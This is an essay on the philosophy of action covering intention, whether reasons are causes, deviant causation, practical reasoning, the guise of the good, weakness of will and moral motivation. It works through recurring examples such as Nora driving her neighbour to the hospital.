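Thompson denies that intending is a mental state. He begins from intentional action, as Anscombe did, and holds that to intend something is to be already in the process of doing it, even if one has hardly started. For example, people say that Kieran "is visiting the zoo next Thursday" days before he goes. Thompson's theory readily unifies the three uses of "intention", since it treats intention for the future as the earliest stage of an intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts as the larger action that explains the smaller one.

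The theory also fits how people explain actions. One can say that a woman is buying paint, or intends to buy it, because she is redecorating or because she intends to redecorate. These explanations seem to be of the same kind, as they would be if intending to redecorate were an early or interrupted form of redecorating. Thompson also points out that people intend *to do* things, but believe *that* something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds neither argument decisive. Someone who thinks intentions are mental states can say that these states serve to guide action, and that only something one can do can be guided. People also explain actions by facts and beliefs ("she is buying paint because there is a sale"), and it is puzzling how beliefs could combine with an intention that isn't a state of mind.

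Thompson's theory has difficulty with mistakes. A man intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turning. If he is no longer under way with that, he has an intention without being under way, and the theory is false. If he is still under way, he is under way with something that has become impossible. His steps no longer follow the shortest route, so it is hard to see what directs them at it except an intention in his mind. This seems to me a more serious problem than the usual one about preparation, that someone who has bought flour and eggs intends to bake but has not yet begun. Thompson can say that being under way comes in very faint degrees, but that does not help with a wrong turning, which is no part of taking the shortest route.

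Other intentions do not correspond to any single action. Someone may intend not to be hit by a car on the way home, or to have either a drink with dinner or a dessert but not both, or to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. In each case, it is hard to say what she is already in the middle of doing. If there is something good on the radio, she will never open the book, and she will have done nothing contrary to her intention. A mental state can easily be negative or conditional, as beliefs often are. But those who say that intentions are mental states still have to explain how someone *carries out* such a state, rather than merely being in it while her body moves. Most answer that the state must cause the action.

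## Are an agent's reasons the causes of what she does?

In the 1950s many philosophers would have denied that mental states cause intentional actions. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which traces the fall and rise of the idea that they do, gives the example of Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. Many philosophers held that this explanation did not cite his decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did most to change their minds, in his 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. He defended *causalism*, the view that someone acts for a reason when mental states such as a desire and a belief cause her action in the right way. Many philosophers now find causalism obvious.

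### Two reasons for one drive

On Davidson's account, an agent who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He calls the attitude a *pro attitude*, a term that covers almost anything that can move a person, including moral principles, economic prejudices and passing urges. She need not think the action worthwhile. Davidson says that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and not believe it worth doing even at the moment he gives in. The attitude and the belief together make up the agent's *primary reason*. People seldom mention both. A man who says he is biting his thumb at you because he wants to insult you need not add that he thinks biting his thumb will insult you.

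Nothing so far requires the reason to be a cause. Davidson argues that it is one, because a person can have a reason for an action and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Suppose Nora drives her elderly neighbour Tom to the hospital. She wants to spare him a journey on two buses, and she believes that the lift will do so. She also wants his cottage, which he is about to sell cheaply to somebody he likes, and she believes that the lift will improve her chances. Either desire, with its belief, would give her a reason to drive him. Yet she may be driving him only to spare him the buses, although she knows that it will help her with the cottage, or she may be driving him only for the cottage. She has the same desires and beliefs in both versions, so having them can't explain the difference. Davidson concludes that to act for a reason, she must act *because* she has it, and he takes this "because"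 to be causal.

Davidson's opponents thought that we give someone's reason by redescribing what he is doing. In an example of A. I. Melden's, a driver raises his arm, and we understand the movement once we learn that he is signalling. Davidson agreed that we do. But a driver who is approaching a turn, and knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, might still raise his arm to wave to a friend. "Signalling" explains the movement only if he raised his arm *in order to* signal, and that is the relation we wanted to understand. Besides, people often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause, as when they call an injury a burn.

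Davidson says that a causal account is the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative", so his argument is not a proof, and an opponent can reply by producing one. He spends much of the paper answering objections to the idea that reasons could be causes.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had argued that causes involve laws, whereas no law tells us what a person will do if someone threatens him. Davidson replied that a law need not be stated in the words we use to describe the cause. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting page 5 events with page 13 events. Similarly, the laws that link Nora's desire to her movements may belong to neurology or physics and contain no word for desire.

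Melden objected that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but wanting to turn on the light seems connected in meaning with turning it on. Davidson answered that such connections hold between descriptions. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by virtue of its words alone, but the fire still had a cause.

Another objection was that people usually know their reasons without collecting evidence, which does not seem to be how anyone learns about causes. Davidson agreed that people usually know their reasons, but pointed out that they can be wrong, particularly when they have two reasons and only one is flattering. A man who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which desire made him do it. This reply also supports causalism, because the man can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which desire made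 him do it.

### Motives that interpret

Anscombe accepted that things in people's minds can cause what they do. A *mental cause*, in her sense, is what someone would mention if asked what she saw, heard, felt or thought that led up to an action or a feeling. The mental cause of a feeling can differ from what the feeling is about. In one of her examples, a child is terrified of a scrap of red cloth on the stairs because he thinks his nurse called it a bit of Satan. He is afraid of the cloth, but the nurse's remark causes his fear.

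Anscombe thought mental causality unimportant in itself. She introduced it to distinguish it from motives, because philosophers had come to describe motives as causes, whereas she held that "a motive is not a cause at all". Her three kinds of motive match the three kinds of answer to "Why?" that give a reason. Nora's motive is *forward-looking* if she gives Tom the lift to get the cottage, *backward-looking* if she does it because he once nursed her mother, and *interpretative* if she does it out of friendship or kindness.

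If Nora acts from gratitude, she must see good or harm in what happened, as the man avenging his brother does. For this reason, Anscombe does not count the past event as a mere mental cause. She admits that people also describe interpretative motives as causes, as in "his love of truth caused him to speak". But she takes them to mean that he spoke *in that* he loved the truth, so they are interpreting his action without mentioning anything that produced it.

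Davidson could accept nearly all of this and say that a motive is a special sort of mental cause, one that includes a thought about what is good or harmful. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, says the real disagreement is over the kind of explanation that makes sense of an action from the agent's point of view. Causalists think that such explanations are a particular sort of causal explanation, and Anscombe thinks that they are not causal at all. "Out of kindness" and "to get the cottage" would both make sense of Nora's drive, and Nora is aware of both. Anscombe therefore has to explain what makes one of them Nora's motive and not the other, if neither has to produce the drive.

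Singh reconstructs an answer for Anscombe, on which reasons are part of an action rather than separate things that precede and cause it. If a woman waves her hand to get your attention, on his reading she acts for that reason because, in waving, she understands herself as getting your attention. Nora would then be acting for Tom's sake if she understands her drive as sparing him the buses. But she also understands it as improving her chances of the cottage. One could require her to understand herself as driving *in order to* spare him the buses, but "in order to" is the relation that needed explaining. She also can't settle the matter by what she tells herself, because Anscombe denied that the man at the pump could choose his intention in that way.

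Carl Ginet and George Wilson offer a different answer. On their view, Nora intends this particular drive to spare Tom the buses, and she has no such intention about the cottage. The intention accompanies what she does and need not cause it. Alfred Mele objected that Nora could have this intention even if only the cottage moved her to drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* defends Wilson and Ginet on the ground that they take acting with an intention to be a basic kind of purposiveness, from which one can explain the rest, and not the mere presence of a mental state. But the same entry points out that if Nora is driving in order to spare Tom the buses, it follows that she wants to spare him and believes that the drive will do it. A causalist can explain why this follows, since these are the states that move her. It is harder to explain if purposiveness is basic.

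Anscombe's defenders can also use her test of what a person would do on learning that her plan will fail. If Tom mentions at the first traffic light that he has sold the cottage, and Nora finds an excuse to turn back, she was not driving for his sake. Causalists use the same evidence, but neither side can use it to define acting for a reason, because Nora might have been driving for the cottage alone and then, on hearing the news, felt sorry for Tom and driven on out of kindness. What she would do is evidence of which reason she is acting on now. Davidson can explain that as the reason that is causing her to drive, while his opponents have so far had to treat acting for a reason as something that can't be explained further.

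### The climber who lets go

Ten years later, Davidson showed that his own answer was incomplete. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls. They give him a reason to let go and cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this *deviant causation*, where the right mental states cause the right movement, but in a way that leaves it unintentional. Bill Brewer says of the same case that the belief and desire matter to what happens, but the fact that they give the climber a reason does not. Any equally frightening thought might have loosened his hands.

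Davidson considered adding a step in which the belief and desire cause the climber to *want* to loosen his hold, and this want causes him to loosen it. The extra step does not help, because the new want could also unnerve him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right causal route.

Some deviant cases go wrong only after the agent has acted. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that an outcome is intentional only if events follow, at least roughly, the agent's reasoning about how to bring it about. The gunman's reasoning did not include a stampede, so he did not kill his victim intentionally. Davidson was unsure whether this dealt with every such case, and it does not rule out the case of the climber, who had reasoned that the man would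 fall if he loosened his hold, as he did. The deviation there occurred between the climber's mental states and the movement of his hands, and nobody plans that part of an action.

Requiring the intention to cause the movement *proximately*, with no attack of nerves in between, would not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that causalists already accept that something comes in between, such as events in the nervous system and often further intentions. They would therefore have to exclude only the wrong intermediaries, and they still couldn't say which those are.

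It seems more promising to ask whether the movement is sensitive to the plan. The climber's nervousness would have opened both hands at once even if he had meant to let go with his left hand first, or to wait until his companion was above a ledge. A climber who lets go intentionally would do it in the way he had planned. This difference is real, but a case from Christopher Peacocke causes trouble for the test. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from his brain and decides to stimulate his nerves so that his body carries them out. The patient's movements match his plans in every detail, yet it is doubtful whether he is the one making them. A causalist can add that the causal route from intention to movement must not include a second person's decision, but she then needs to explain why an artificial nerve doing the same job would be acceptable.

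Other causalists require the intention to *guide* the movement until it is complete. Someone who lowers a companion on a rope adjusts her grip as she goes, whereas the nervous climber loses control as soon as his fingers slip. The requirement is not circular, because we can understand how a spider adjusts its legs as it crosses a wall without supposing that it has intentions. The proposal assumes that there are *basic* actions, which a person does not perform by doing something else, and some philosophers deny this.

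Opponents of causalism also appeal to guidance. Harry Frankfurt described a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. He is in charge of the car because he is ready to intervene, although he isn't causing it to move. But his being in charge still depends on causation, since he would not be in charge if his wishes could have no effect on the brakes. Guidance is probably the best of the repairs for the climber case, but it does not by itself solve the problem about Nora, since either of her desires would guide the car along the same roads to the same hospital. To find out which desire is guiding her, one has to look for a point at which they would lead her to do different things.

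Anscombe thought the search hopeless. In a late reply to Davidson, which Singh quotes, she wrote that "any recognizable causal connexions would be 'wrong'". She argued that whatever connection someone found, we could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. But being able to ask this does not show that the answer is no. People could once ask whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it was. Singh also counts the causalists' lack of success in her favour. This is better evidence, but only against *defining* acting for a reason in causal terms. Davidson gave up hope of such a definition and still believed that reasons are causes. Similarly, people know that a photograph of Tom must owe its look to Tom in the right way, though they cannot list all the wrong ways. The subtitle of *On deviant causal chains* is "no need for a general criterion", and a causalist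 who takes that view can accept the climber example and still hold that reasons are causes.

The alternative has a similar problem. *Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul, 2011) examines the Anscombean idea that an agent's practical thought gives her action its form, and argues that her thought and action can fail to match on this view too. Nora's afternoon might be an example, since its structure differs from the one she has in mind. She thinks of the whole outing as being for Tom's comfort, but she takes the long way round to pass the cottage, keeps him talking about its price when he is tired, and leaves once he has promised to consider her.

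### What Nora's reason was

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a reason is, and the two disputes are easy to confuse. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, while a normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. Davidson's primary reason is a pair of mental states. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, says this kind of view makes reasons "psychological parts" of the people who have them, and Singh calls it *psychologism*. But if you ask Nora why she is driving Tom to the hospital, she will probably say that he has an appointment, which is about Tom rather than her own mind.

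Jonathan Dancy thinks that we should take such answers at face value. Tom's appointment counts in favour of the lift, and Nora's belief that he has one does not. If a motivating reason were always a mental state, people would never act for the considerations that favour what they do. Occasionally, though, a belief is someone's reason. A man who thinks that his neighbours are listening to him through the taps may call a plumber for the reason that they are listening, but if he goes to a doctor because he *believes* that they are listening, he is acting for a different reason.

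Action on a false belief is the main difficulty for this view. Suppose the hospital has cancelled Tom's appointment and nobody has told him. Nora can't be acting on the fact that he has an appointment, because he doesn't have one. But she still believes he does, and the belief moves her just as it would if it were true. So a defender of psychologism concludes that her belief is the reason in both cases. Davidson similarly says that if a man steps on your toes because he believes you stepped on his, the belief explains his action whether or not it is true.

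Dancy replies that Nora's reason was that Tom had an appointment, and that we can say so even if we add "though in fact he didn't". This keeps her reason the same in both cases, but it means that something that is not so can explain what somebody does. Maria Alvarez avoids that result by holding that reasons are facts. On her view, when Nora is mistaken she acts on something she merely takes to be a reason, and the fact that she believed Tom had an appointment explains her drive. Alvarez's view seems preferable because it separates what Nora had in view when she set out from what an observer should mention to explain why she did, which psychologism does not distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* similarly describes a motivating reason as what the agent *takes* to favour her action and is guided by.

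None of this decides whether reasons are causes. Someone who thinks that Nora's reason is a fact about Tom can still say that the fact moves her by causing her to believe it, and Singh notes that many who reject psychologism remain causalists. On Singh's reading, Anscombe rejects both psychologism and causalism. For her, the reason is *what* Nora thinks, and it belongs to the action without causing it.

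### Did she act from kindness?

If Nora drove Tom only for the sake of the cottage, what she did was useful but not kind, even though she also had a kind wish. To judge whether she acted from kindness, we therefore need Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting because of it. Causalism also gives a clear account of how Nora could be wrong about her own reasons. A friend who has noticed that she offers lifts only to people with something to sell may know them better than she does.

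On the other hand, an act can result from a kind wish and do some good without being kind. Suppose that in the waiting room Nora wants so much to comfort Tom that she becomes flustered and knocks over a vase, which makes him laugh for the first time in weeks. Her wish caused his comfort, but knocking over the vase was not a kind act. As long as causalists cannot say in general which causal routes from wish to act are the right ones, they have to rely on our judgement that someone acted from kindness to recognise the right route, so they cannot use the route to correct that judgement.

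Anscombe's account directs attention to what we can see Nora do, such as whether she waits with Tom, whether she lets him rest, and how often she mentions the cottage. But Singh thinks that Anscombe must also deny that people can be mistaken about their reasons for acting. Anscombe classed an action as voluntary but not intentional if the agent says "I don't know why I did it", and she would not allow that he had a hidden reason, even if psychoanalysis later persuaded him to accept one. If this were right, ethics would lose a good deal, because a flatterer who sincerely believed she was kind would therefore be kind. Anscombe's followers would do better to give up this claim. They already hold that the man at the pump can't make it true, just by thinking it, that he is only earning his wages, and they can say the same of Nora and her kindness.

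Less depends on whether reasons are facts or mental states. The lift is just as kind if the hospital has cancelled the appointment, and everyone in the dispute can accept this because they all allow that Nora was thinking of Tom's needs as she saw them. Davidson's view doesn't make her selfish either, since the desire she acts on is for Tom to be spared the buses, not for the satisfaction of sparing him. The dispute matters more when we want to praise her for doing the right thing for the right reason. If her reason is that Tom is ill, then her reason is also what makes the lift worth giving. A defender of psychologism, who holds that her reason is a belief about his illness, has to explain why acting on that belief deserves the same praise.

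## How does practical reasoning lead to action?

Nora thought about how a lift would help Tom, and then she drove him to the hospital. Reasoning usually leads from some beliefs to a further belief, but hers led to an action. Aristotle described this kind of reasoning in examples that philosophers now call *practical syllogisms*, in which someone wants something, works out how to get it, and acts.

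Anscombe thought that modern philosophers had misunderstood these examples by treating practical reasoning as an ordinary proof whose conclusion happens to be "I ought to do such-and-such". In the reasoning that interested her, the conclusion is an action, and the premises show the point of doing it. Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* reports her reply that, if the modern philosophers were right, reasoning about what to do would be no more a special form of reasoning than reasoning about mince pies. A person can also accept a proof that he ought to get up and still stay in his chair.

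### Tripe and Vitamin X

*The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) examines at length one of Anscombe's examples, in which a man reflects that Vitamin X is good for men over 60, that he is over 60, that pigs' tripe is full of Vitamin X, and that there is some tripe in front of him. He takes some. Taking it is the conclusion of his reasoning, and although he may also say "So I'll have some", the words only accompany that conclusion. The premises prove at most that the dish is a kind of food that is good for him, and he could agree with that without eating any.

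Now suppose he learns that the tripe is his neighbour's dinner. Everything he thought about Vitamin X, his age and the dish is still true, but eating it is no longer a good idea. Further facts cannot undermine a deductive proof in this way. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him. But a way of getting one thing a man wants may deprive him of something else he wants, or wrong somebody, and no list of premises rules out every such possibility. The grocer's bill was open-ended in the same way, since a further fact about a film could cancel the debt.

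The man's wish for health is not among his premises. Anscombe explains why with the example of someone who goes to Hereford market because it has good Jersey cows. He goes because he wants a cow, but "I want a Jersey cow" isn't a step in his reasoning. His aim determines what he should do given that the cows are good. If he were trying to ruin the farm, he might stay away from Hereford for that reason. People do sometimes reason from their own wants. In an example that Anscombe took from Anselm Müller, someone goes to a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. She reasons from the fact that she has this want, but her aim is to be rid of it.

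Like the series of descriptions of the man at the pump, the syllogism sets out an order in what people do, and they need not think through its steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* raises the worry that we would not learn much about how people make chairs by thinking about what chairs look like. Candace Vogler, who follows Anscombe, replies that whether an action is rational does not depend on which thoughts led up to it. This answers the worry, but it also means that the syllogism explains much less about how people reach decisions than about what it is for an action to have a point.

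### One logic with two uses

Joseph Raz holds that anyone who relies on the premises of a valid argument but refuses its conclusion makes a mistake. By that standard, the man with the tripe may not be reasoning at all, since he could have taken a vitamin pill instead without making a mistake. If people reasoned practically only when they took the one means that would achieve their end, hardly anyone would count as reasoning, because there is nearly always another way. For example, a hungry woman who eats a sandwich could have had soup instead.

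Anthony Kenny tried to give practical reasoning rules of its own. His main rule reverses ordinary logic. Whenever B follows from A, a person whose goal is B may conclude in favour of A. If I hug Fred, it follows that I hug someone, so a person whose goal is to hug someone may decide to hug Fred. Anscombe objected in "Practical Inference" (1974) that this allows too much. If a commuter takes the train and sets fire to her shed, it follows that she takes the train, so by Kenny's rule a commuter whose goal is to take the train may decide to do both. The rule also allows too little. She cannot travel without a ticket, but buying one doesn't entail that she travels, so the rule doesn't let her conclude that she should buy it.

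Anscombe came to think that practical reasoning needs no separate logic. Suppose that plants grow spectacularly if they are fed certain substances, and that putting these substances in the soil will feed the plants. A botanist who finds the substances in the soil can predict spectacular growth, and a gardener who wants such growth can put them there. Both rely on the same two facts but use them for different purposes. In *Intention*, Anscombe had said that practical reasoning differs in form from reasoning towards a truth, and she now retracted her criticism of Aristotle on this point. Small thinks that she conceded too much, and that putting these facts to practical use involves a distinctive form of reasoning.

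Her later view makes it easier to answer Raz. The gardener has found *a* way to make her plants grow, and nothing obliges her to use it if another would do as well. She could still make mistakes, such as putting in a substance that kills the plants. We can also distinguish the man's conclusion from a movement that his thoughts merely set off, because he would put down his fork if he learned that tripe contained no Vitamin X.

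A person can reason well in this sense and still act wickedly. On Anscombe's account, practical reasoning can be valid even if its end is bad, just as a proof can be valid even if a premise is false. In her essay *Practical Truth*, she imagines a man who, by signing a petition, joins a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation, keeps a promise, and avoids trouble with the conspirators who got the promise out of him. He may have made no mistake in his reasoning, but Anscombe holds that what he did was bad because of what he was prepared to aim at.

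### The saucer of mud

Since practical reasoning starts from something wanted, Anscombe needed an account of wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire lists many signs that someone wants tea, such as that she makes a cup, finds the thought of it pleasant, and her thoughts keep returning to it. Anscombe thought the basic sign of wanting was "trying to get". She set aside idle wishes and pangs of longing, because a person can have these and do nothing about them. A dog that scratches at the door wants to go out in her sense, because it is trying to get something it is in some way aware of, and it doesn't need to have any particular feeling.

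People, unlike dogs, can also say what they want a thing for, and Anscombe thought that this limits what they can intelligibly want. Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud and, when you ask what for, says he just wants it. She thinks you would try to find out what he saw in it, perhaps that it is a symbol of something or that he likes the feel of it. If he says that anything can be an object of desire and that this happens to be his, she calls his answer "fair nonsense". He has to give what she calls a *desirability characterisation*, a description of the thing after which there is no point in asking what he wants it for. He may be mistaken about the mud, but *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe as adding that the good he believes it has "must really be one of the many forms of good". If he thinks the mud will cure his rheumatism, he is probably wrong, but a cure would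 be a real good.

Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, suspects that the saucer of mud example is persuasive partly because of its grammar. People want *to do* things or want things to happen, and a saucer of mud is neither. Warren Quinn avoids this problem by imagining a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, although he has no interest in hearing anything. We can predict what this man will do, but we have no idea what he sees in it. Someone who rejects Anscombe's view can reply that the man is merely very odd and wants the radios on.

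Her view is a version of the *guise of the good*. In *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Orsi states this as the thesis that an agent can want something, or intentionally do or pursue it, only if and because it seems good to her in some respect or other. It need not seem good overall or morally good, so a ruthless man who sees only profit in a fraud is not a counterexample. But the apparent good must explain why the agent wants or pursues the thing. If a woman notices that her revenge will also be good exercise, this doesn't show that she is taking revenge under the guise of the good.

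Williams thought that a person has to take an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking it good. Whether he was right depends on what "seems good" means. Raz takes it to mean that the agent *believes* there is some good in what she does. A baby reaching for a rattle presumably has no beliefs about goodness, so Raz's version would imply that babies don't act intentionally, or at least not in the way adults do. For Tenenbaum, wanting something is itself a way of taking it to be good, as believing something is a way of taking it to be true. This view also helps explain Gary Watson's squash player, who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket, though he thinks doing so has no value. Tenenbaum says that hitting the opponent still looks good to the player, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal.

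Tenenbaum's version avoids more counterexamples than Raz's, but it is harder to distinguish from the claim that people want what they want. Thomas Hobbes held that people call "good" whatever they desire. If he was right, the guise of the good is true but explains nothing. Tenenbaum therefore needs a difference between something seeming good to a person and the person being drawn to it. The radio man is meant to illustrate this difference, because he is drawn to turning on radios but sees nothing good in having them on. But it is unclear how Tenenbaum would refute someone who insisted that turned-on radios *do* seem good to the man.

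### Spite, despair and Satan

In 1979 Michael Stocker complained that philosophers overwhelmingly believed that "the good and only the good attracts". Much of the later argument concerns people who seem to do things because those things are bad. Augustine wrote that when he stole pears as a boy, he had no motive except wickedness itself. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan makes evil his good. Anscombe argued that even Satan sees some good in this, namely "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". David Velleman objected that a Satan who needed such a justification would still be a lover of the good at heart. *Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) proposes instead that such agents love success in what they do, whether or not they see any value in it. Tenenbaum doubts that Satan loves badness as such, since nobody supposes he is drawn to foul-tasting food or badly played music.

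Ordinary spite is a better test than the devil, whose psychology we can only guess at. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, considers someone who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt. She may admit that this makes the remark thoroughly bad. Raz, in *The Guise of the Bad*, distinguishes acting for the reason that an action is bad from being moved by the features that make it bad. Most spite seems to be of the second kind. The speaker wants to cause pain, perhaps to get even or to feel powerful, and the pain is also what makes the remark bad. But if she denies wanting to get even or to feel anything, a defender of the guise of the good has to say that she is mistaken about herself or that her remark makes no more sense than turning on radios. Neither answer is very convincing, given how common spite is.

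Despair raises two separate problems. Stocker pointed out that a depressed person may see that getting up would be good and have no wish to do it. This refutes the claim that people want whatever they judge good, but not the guise of the good, which is the converse claim that people want only what seems good to them. Stocker's description may also not hold for depression in general. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a writer who was once unable to leave bed recalls desperately wanting to get up. Velleman's despairing agent is a greater threat to the guise of the good because he acts. Fremstedal (2023) reports that Velleman regards despair as almost a paradigm of diabolic evil, the pursuit of the bad because it is bad. A man whose marriage has ended, for example, might try to wreck his career because that is the worst thing he can do to himself. A defender could answer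 that the man sees this as a punishment he deserves, and justice is a form of good. But that answer is a guess unless we find that he stops once he thinks he doesn't deserve it.

Kieran Setiya's objection, which does not depend on strange characters, starts by accepting Anscombe's view that someone who acts for a reason knows the answer to the question "Why?". But this answer gives the person's motivating reason, which need not also be a normative reason. So John can do something because of a certain fact even though that fact is no reason at all to do it. Setiya asks why John couldn't believe both of these things while he acts.

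Tenenbaum replies that two statements can be compatible even if nobody could sensibly believe both about themselves. "It is raining and I don't believe it is raining" might well be true of you, but you could not sincerely assert it. The reply exposes a gap in Setiya's argument, but it doesn't show that John's state of mind is impossible. His case also seems different from the one about rain, because we understand someone who says, "I'm lighting this because I'm bored, and boredom is no reason at all to smoke." A defender can plausibly say that relief from boredom still seems good to her, but that version of the thesis was hard to distinguish from saying that she wants a cigarette.

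If the guise of the good is true, a bad action fails by a standard that every agent is trying to meet, as a false belief fails by the standard of truth. Someone can still act badly without having reasoned badly. People can reach false beliefs by reasoning carefully from misleading evidence, and a boy who has grown up among bandits might reason carefully to a robbery. If Setiya is right, a bad action need not fail by any standard the agent is trying to meet, since a spiteful remark, for example, might achieve everything the speaker was aiming at.

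### Watching television before an exam

A student thinks it would be better to study for tomorrow's exam than to watch a whole season of her favourite series, but she watches the series anyway. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. It is a problem for the view that people who act intentionally judge that what they are doing is best, but not for the view that they only pursue *some* good, since the series is enjoyable.

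Davidson thought something close to this. In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" he set out three principles that seemed true to him. The first is that when people are free to do either of two things and intentionally do one of them, they do the one they want more. The second is that if they judge one thing better than another, they want it more. The third is that people sometimes freely and intentionally do what they judge to be worse. The first two seem to imply that the student, who judges studying better and is free to study, will not watch television instead.

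Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgements the student makes. Her *all things considered* judgement is that, given everything relevant, it is best to study. Her *all-out*, or unconditional, judgement is that it is best to watch television. These do not contradict each other, just as "given the clouds, it will probably rain" does not contradict "it won't rain". The all-out judgement matches what she wants most and what she does, so his first two principles still hold. She is irrational because she hasn't based her all-out judgement on everything she takes to be relevant, as people ought to.

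The main difficulty is that weak-willed people often seem to act against their all-out judgement too. At the start of the fourth episode the student may say, "I should be studying", without adding "given everything". Davidson must say that she also judges, without qualification, that watching is best, but the only sign of this judgement is that she is watching. Tenenbaum suggests that she need not compare the options a second time. Watching seems good to her, and she acts on that appearance although she has already found it outweighed, as people sometimes believe what they want to after seeing that the evidence for it is worthless. On his view, acting on that appearance isn't believing that watching is best, so she can still believe that studying is best. His account describes the student better than Davidson's does, but it gives up Davidson's simple link between what people judge better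 and what they want more.

On either account, weakness of will is a failure of reasoning, whether or not the action is bad. A burglar who judges it best to rob a house tonight but stays home out of laziness makes the same mistake as the student, even though his neighbours benefit.

Richard Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. He thinks a weak-willed person gives up her resolutions too readily, whatever she judges to be best. Suppose two students both think it best to study on Thursday, but only one decided on Monday to do it. If neither studies, only the one who had decided can be weak-willed on this view. Explaining what a decision adds to a judgement requires an account of intentions for the future.

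### A weekend in Leeds

In Bratman's planning theory, intention involves commitment and is not merely "predominant desire", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* puts it. Suppose that Priya can't decide whether to visit her brother in Leeds on Saturday or paint the kitchen. She wants to go to Leeds more than she wants to paint, but she doesn't yet intend to go, because she is still thinking about it. On Tuesday she decides to go. Her desire may be no stronger than it was on Monday, but she now treats the matter as settled.

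Once Priya has decided to go, she reasons about how to get there instead of whether to go. When a friend wants help moving house on Saturday, she says no, though she would like to do both. She can want to do two things that she can't do together, but Bratman's demand for consistency, which mattered in the case of the two targets, rules out *intending* both. It also rules out continuing to plan on the 9.15 if she learns that no trains are running.

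He also thinks that rational planning requires *means–end coherence*. If Priya intends to go by train and believes that she must buy a ticket by Thursday to do so, she is irrational if she keeps that intention without intending to buy one. She doesn't have to settle everything at once, and can wait until Saturday to decide where to have lunch. She should reconsider the visit if her brother falls ill, but not every time she notices the kitchen, because she has limited time to think and her brother has already bought food for two.

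On Bratman's view, Priya's practical reasoning can therefore end in an intention on Tuesday, four days before her journey. Anscombe's claim that practical reasoning ends in action fits the man with the tripe, because he can eat at once. To apply it to Priya, we have to say either that she reaches a conclusion only when she boards the train, or that she is already on her way to Leeds in Michael Thompson's extended sense. It is simpler to say that she has reached a conclusion and has not yet acted on it.

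The demand for coherence raises a problem when the intention is foolish. Suppose Priya has instead decided to cycle to Leeds through a January storm to win a five-pound bet. She won't get there unless she oils the chain. If her intention gives her a reason to oil it, she seems to have created a reason for part of a stupid plan merely by adopting the plan, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*. And if her intention gives her a reason to set out, she could make any journey more reasonable by deciding on it.

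Bratman answers that an intention provides a framework for further reasoning, rather than one more consideration in favour of going. It settles which problems Priya needs to solve and which options she can ignore. John Broome answers that rationality forbids only the combination of intending to cycle, believing that she must oil the chain to do so, and not intending to oil it. She can avoid this combination by oiling the chain or by giving up the trip, and in a storm she should give up the trip. This removes the invented reason, but it also means that on Thursday Priya could meet the demand about her train ticket just as well by dropping the visit as by buying the ticket. If she ought to buy it, that must be because her brother is expecting her or because people who reopen every decision get little done, not because of coherence alone.

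Bad people can satisfy both of Bratman's demands. If the members of a gang plan a robbery, check that their plans are consistent, and arrange the getaway car they need, they have reasoned as planners should. A robber who forgets the car is more irrational than one who remembers it. To show that the whole gang is irrational, we would need a stricter demand that applies to anyone who acts at all, and some philosophers have tried to derive one from the nature of agency.

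## Must a moral judgement move the person who makes it?

A robber may say that robbery is wrong. *Motivational internalists* hold that if he means it, he must be at least slightly inclined not to rob, even if his greed is stronger. *Externalists* hold that he could mean it and be completely indifferent. They think moral judgements motivate only people who also have a desire that acting morally would satisfy, such as the desire to be good or to be well thought of.

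This dispute about psychology affects what a moral judgement can be. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith set out three plausible claims that apparently cannot all be true.

1. A moral judgement, such as "robbery is wrong", expresses a belief, which can be true or false.
2. Anyone who makes a moral judgement is motivated, at least a little, to act on it.
3. Beliefs alone never motivate. To be moved, a person also needs a desire, and no belief guarantees that she has one.

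If all three were true, the judgement that robbery is wrong would be a belief that always brings motivation with it, and there are no such beliefs.

Noncognitivists reject the first claim and think that moral judgements express attitudes or, as Hare held, prescriptions. They can easily explain why these judgements motivate, but find it harder to explain how a person could be mistaken about slavery. Externalists reject the second claim, so they can treat moral facts like any other facts, which a person might know and not care about. Others reject the third and think that a belief can move a person without help from a desire she already had. Finlay (2012) adds in *Metaethics* that some philosophers regard moral judgements as a third kind of attitude, with features of both beliefs and desires.

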